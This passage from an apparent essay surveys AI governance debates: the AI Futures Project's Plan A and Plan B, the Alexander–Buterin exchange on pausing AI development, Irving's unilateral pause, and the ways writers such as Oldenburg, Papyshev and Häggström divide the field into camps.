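A government can combine these responses, for example by seeking a ban or a slowdown first and deciding in advance what to do if that fails. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the group's preferred outcome, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all advance slowly together. The great powers also keep the means to destroy each other's AI computing power. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than in 2030, when the group supposes it would otherwise have arrived.

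Plan A slows AI down, regulates it through inspections and uses the added years to prepare. It still aims at superintelligence, so it does not serve people who want AI to shrink.

Lifland hopes the United States could negotiate such a deal during an early pause. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the cautious resumption he proposes would become Plan B, which also includes efforts to slow China down.

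The pause and the fallback, Plan B, both use up the same American lead over China. If four months of talks fail while China continues AI development, a lead of 6 to 12 months shrinks to between 2 and 8, leaving less time for the safety research Plan B needs. Someone must also decide when the talks have failed. A government could declare failure early because it wants to race, or keep talking until the lead is gone because it fears racing.

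The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also prefers a global pause but worries that people are neglecting the fallback. In his fallback, the companies that care most about alignment stay ahead for now. When they are close to building superintelligence, they pause together, use their whole lead for safety research, and release their system just before a careless rival can release one. He leaves this research until the last moment because the models will then be closest to the dangerous ones. He is arguing against the view that companies and their employees should simply stop, alone if necessary, and warn the public.

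Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this fallback is much the same as nationalist racing. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that they can be careful later. He tests a strategy by asking whether the world would be better if everyone followed it. A plan to win because one is right fails this test, since rivals also believe they are right. The comparison is fair about what the companies would do before the final pause, but it leaves out that Alexander would rather have no race, while a nationalist may want to win one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also criticizes Alexander severely, but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

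In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a compromise in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if no other company follows. The company would give up part of its lead to find out whether others will stop. Irving warns that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals intend. This warning applies equally to a government deciding whether to move from Plan A to Plan B.

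The AI Futures Project argues that most policies look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) adds that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth. Writing such a story can expose contradictions, but it can't show that the story is likely. In *Plan A*, the two governments reach their agreement only just in time.

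### Drawing the camps

People often explain these disagreements by dividing the participants into camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev identify three and study one text from each. An essay by MIRI represents those who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. They compare how the texts describe the future, society, science and people's power to change course. MIRI would put global institutions in charge, Andreessen would rely on entrepreneurs, and DAIR would turn to the communities that technology has harmed, which may refuse to have a system built.

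Despite these differences, Oldenburg and Papyshev find all three texts deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. The charge is partly unfair, because a warning that a river will flood a town unless somebody builds a dam implies that the outcome depends on people. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments try policies on a small scale and revise them as evidence arrives. This approach suits harms that can be observed and corrected, and they acknowledge the objection that some catastrophes may leave no second chance.

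Choosing one text per camp hides disagreements within each camp. MIRI represents everyone who fears extinction, including Amodei, who wants to keep building AI. Acceleration is represented by Andreessen, which leaves out Buterin's wish to choose which technologies to speed up.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes a triangle of AI ethics, AI safety and accelerationism. AI ethics deals mainly with present harms such as bias, and AI safety mainly with extinction. Any two of the three can unite against the third, depending on the question.

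| Question | Who sides together | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk of extinction real? | Ethics and accelerationism, as in a public debate in June 2023 | Safety |
| Should developers be more cautious? | Ethics and safety | Accelerationism |
| Is superintelligence a worthy goal? | Safety and accelerationism, according to the ethicist Émile Torres | Ethics |

Häggström favours the alliance for caution and says openly that his sympathies lie with AI safety. He cites two preliminary studies suggesting that concern about extinction doesn't take attention away from present harms. In one, attention and resources for AI ethics grew in 2023 after the open letters about extinction. In the other, people who had first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on present harms. He is less persuasive when he speculates about the psychological reasons ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction,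 since an ethicist could just as easily speculate about his.

The triangle shows alliances that a list of camps obscures, but its "safety" corner includes many different positions. As Häggström notes, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all endorsed a warning about extinction and kept racing. Neither the triangle nor the list has a separate place for degrowth, whose supporters may share DAIR's distrust of markets and MIRI's wish to stop AI development.

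Sorting plans instead of people avoids some of this. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post, rejects the usual division between those who would race to superintelligence and those who wouldn't. Its first plan is to stop the race by international agreement, and only then look for a safe way to build superintelligence. Someone who never wants superintelligence and someone who is eager for it could work together on the first half of that plan, and they wouldn't have to resolve their disagreement until the race had stopped.
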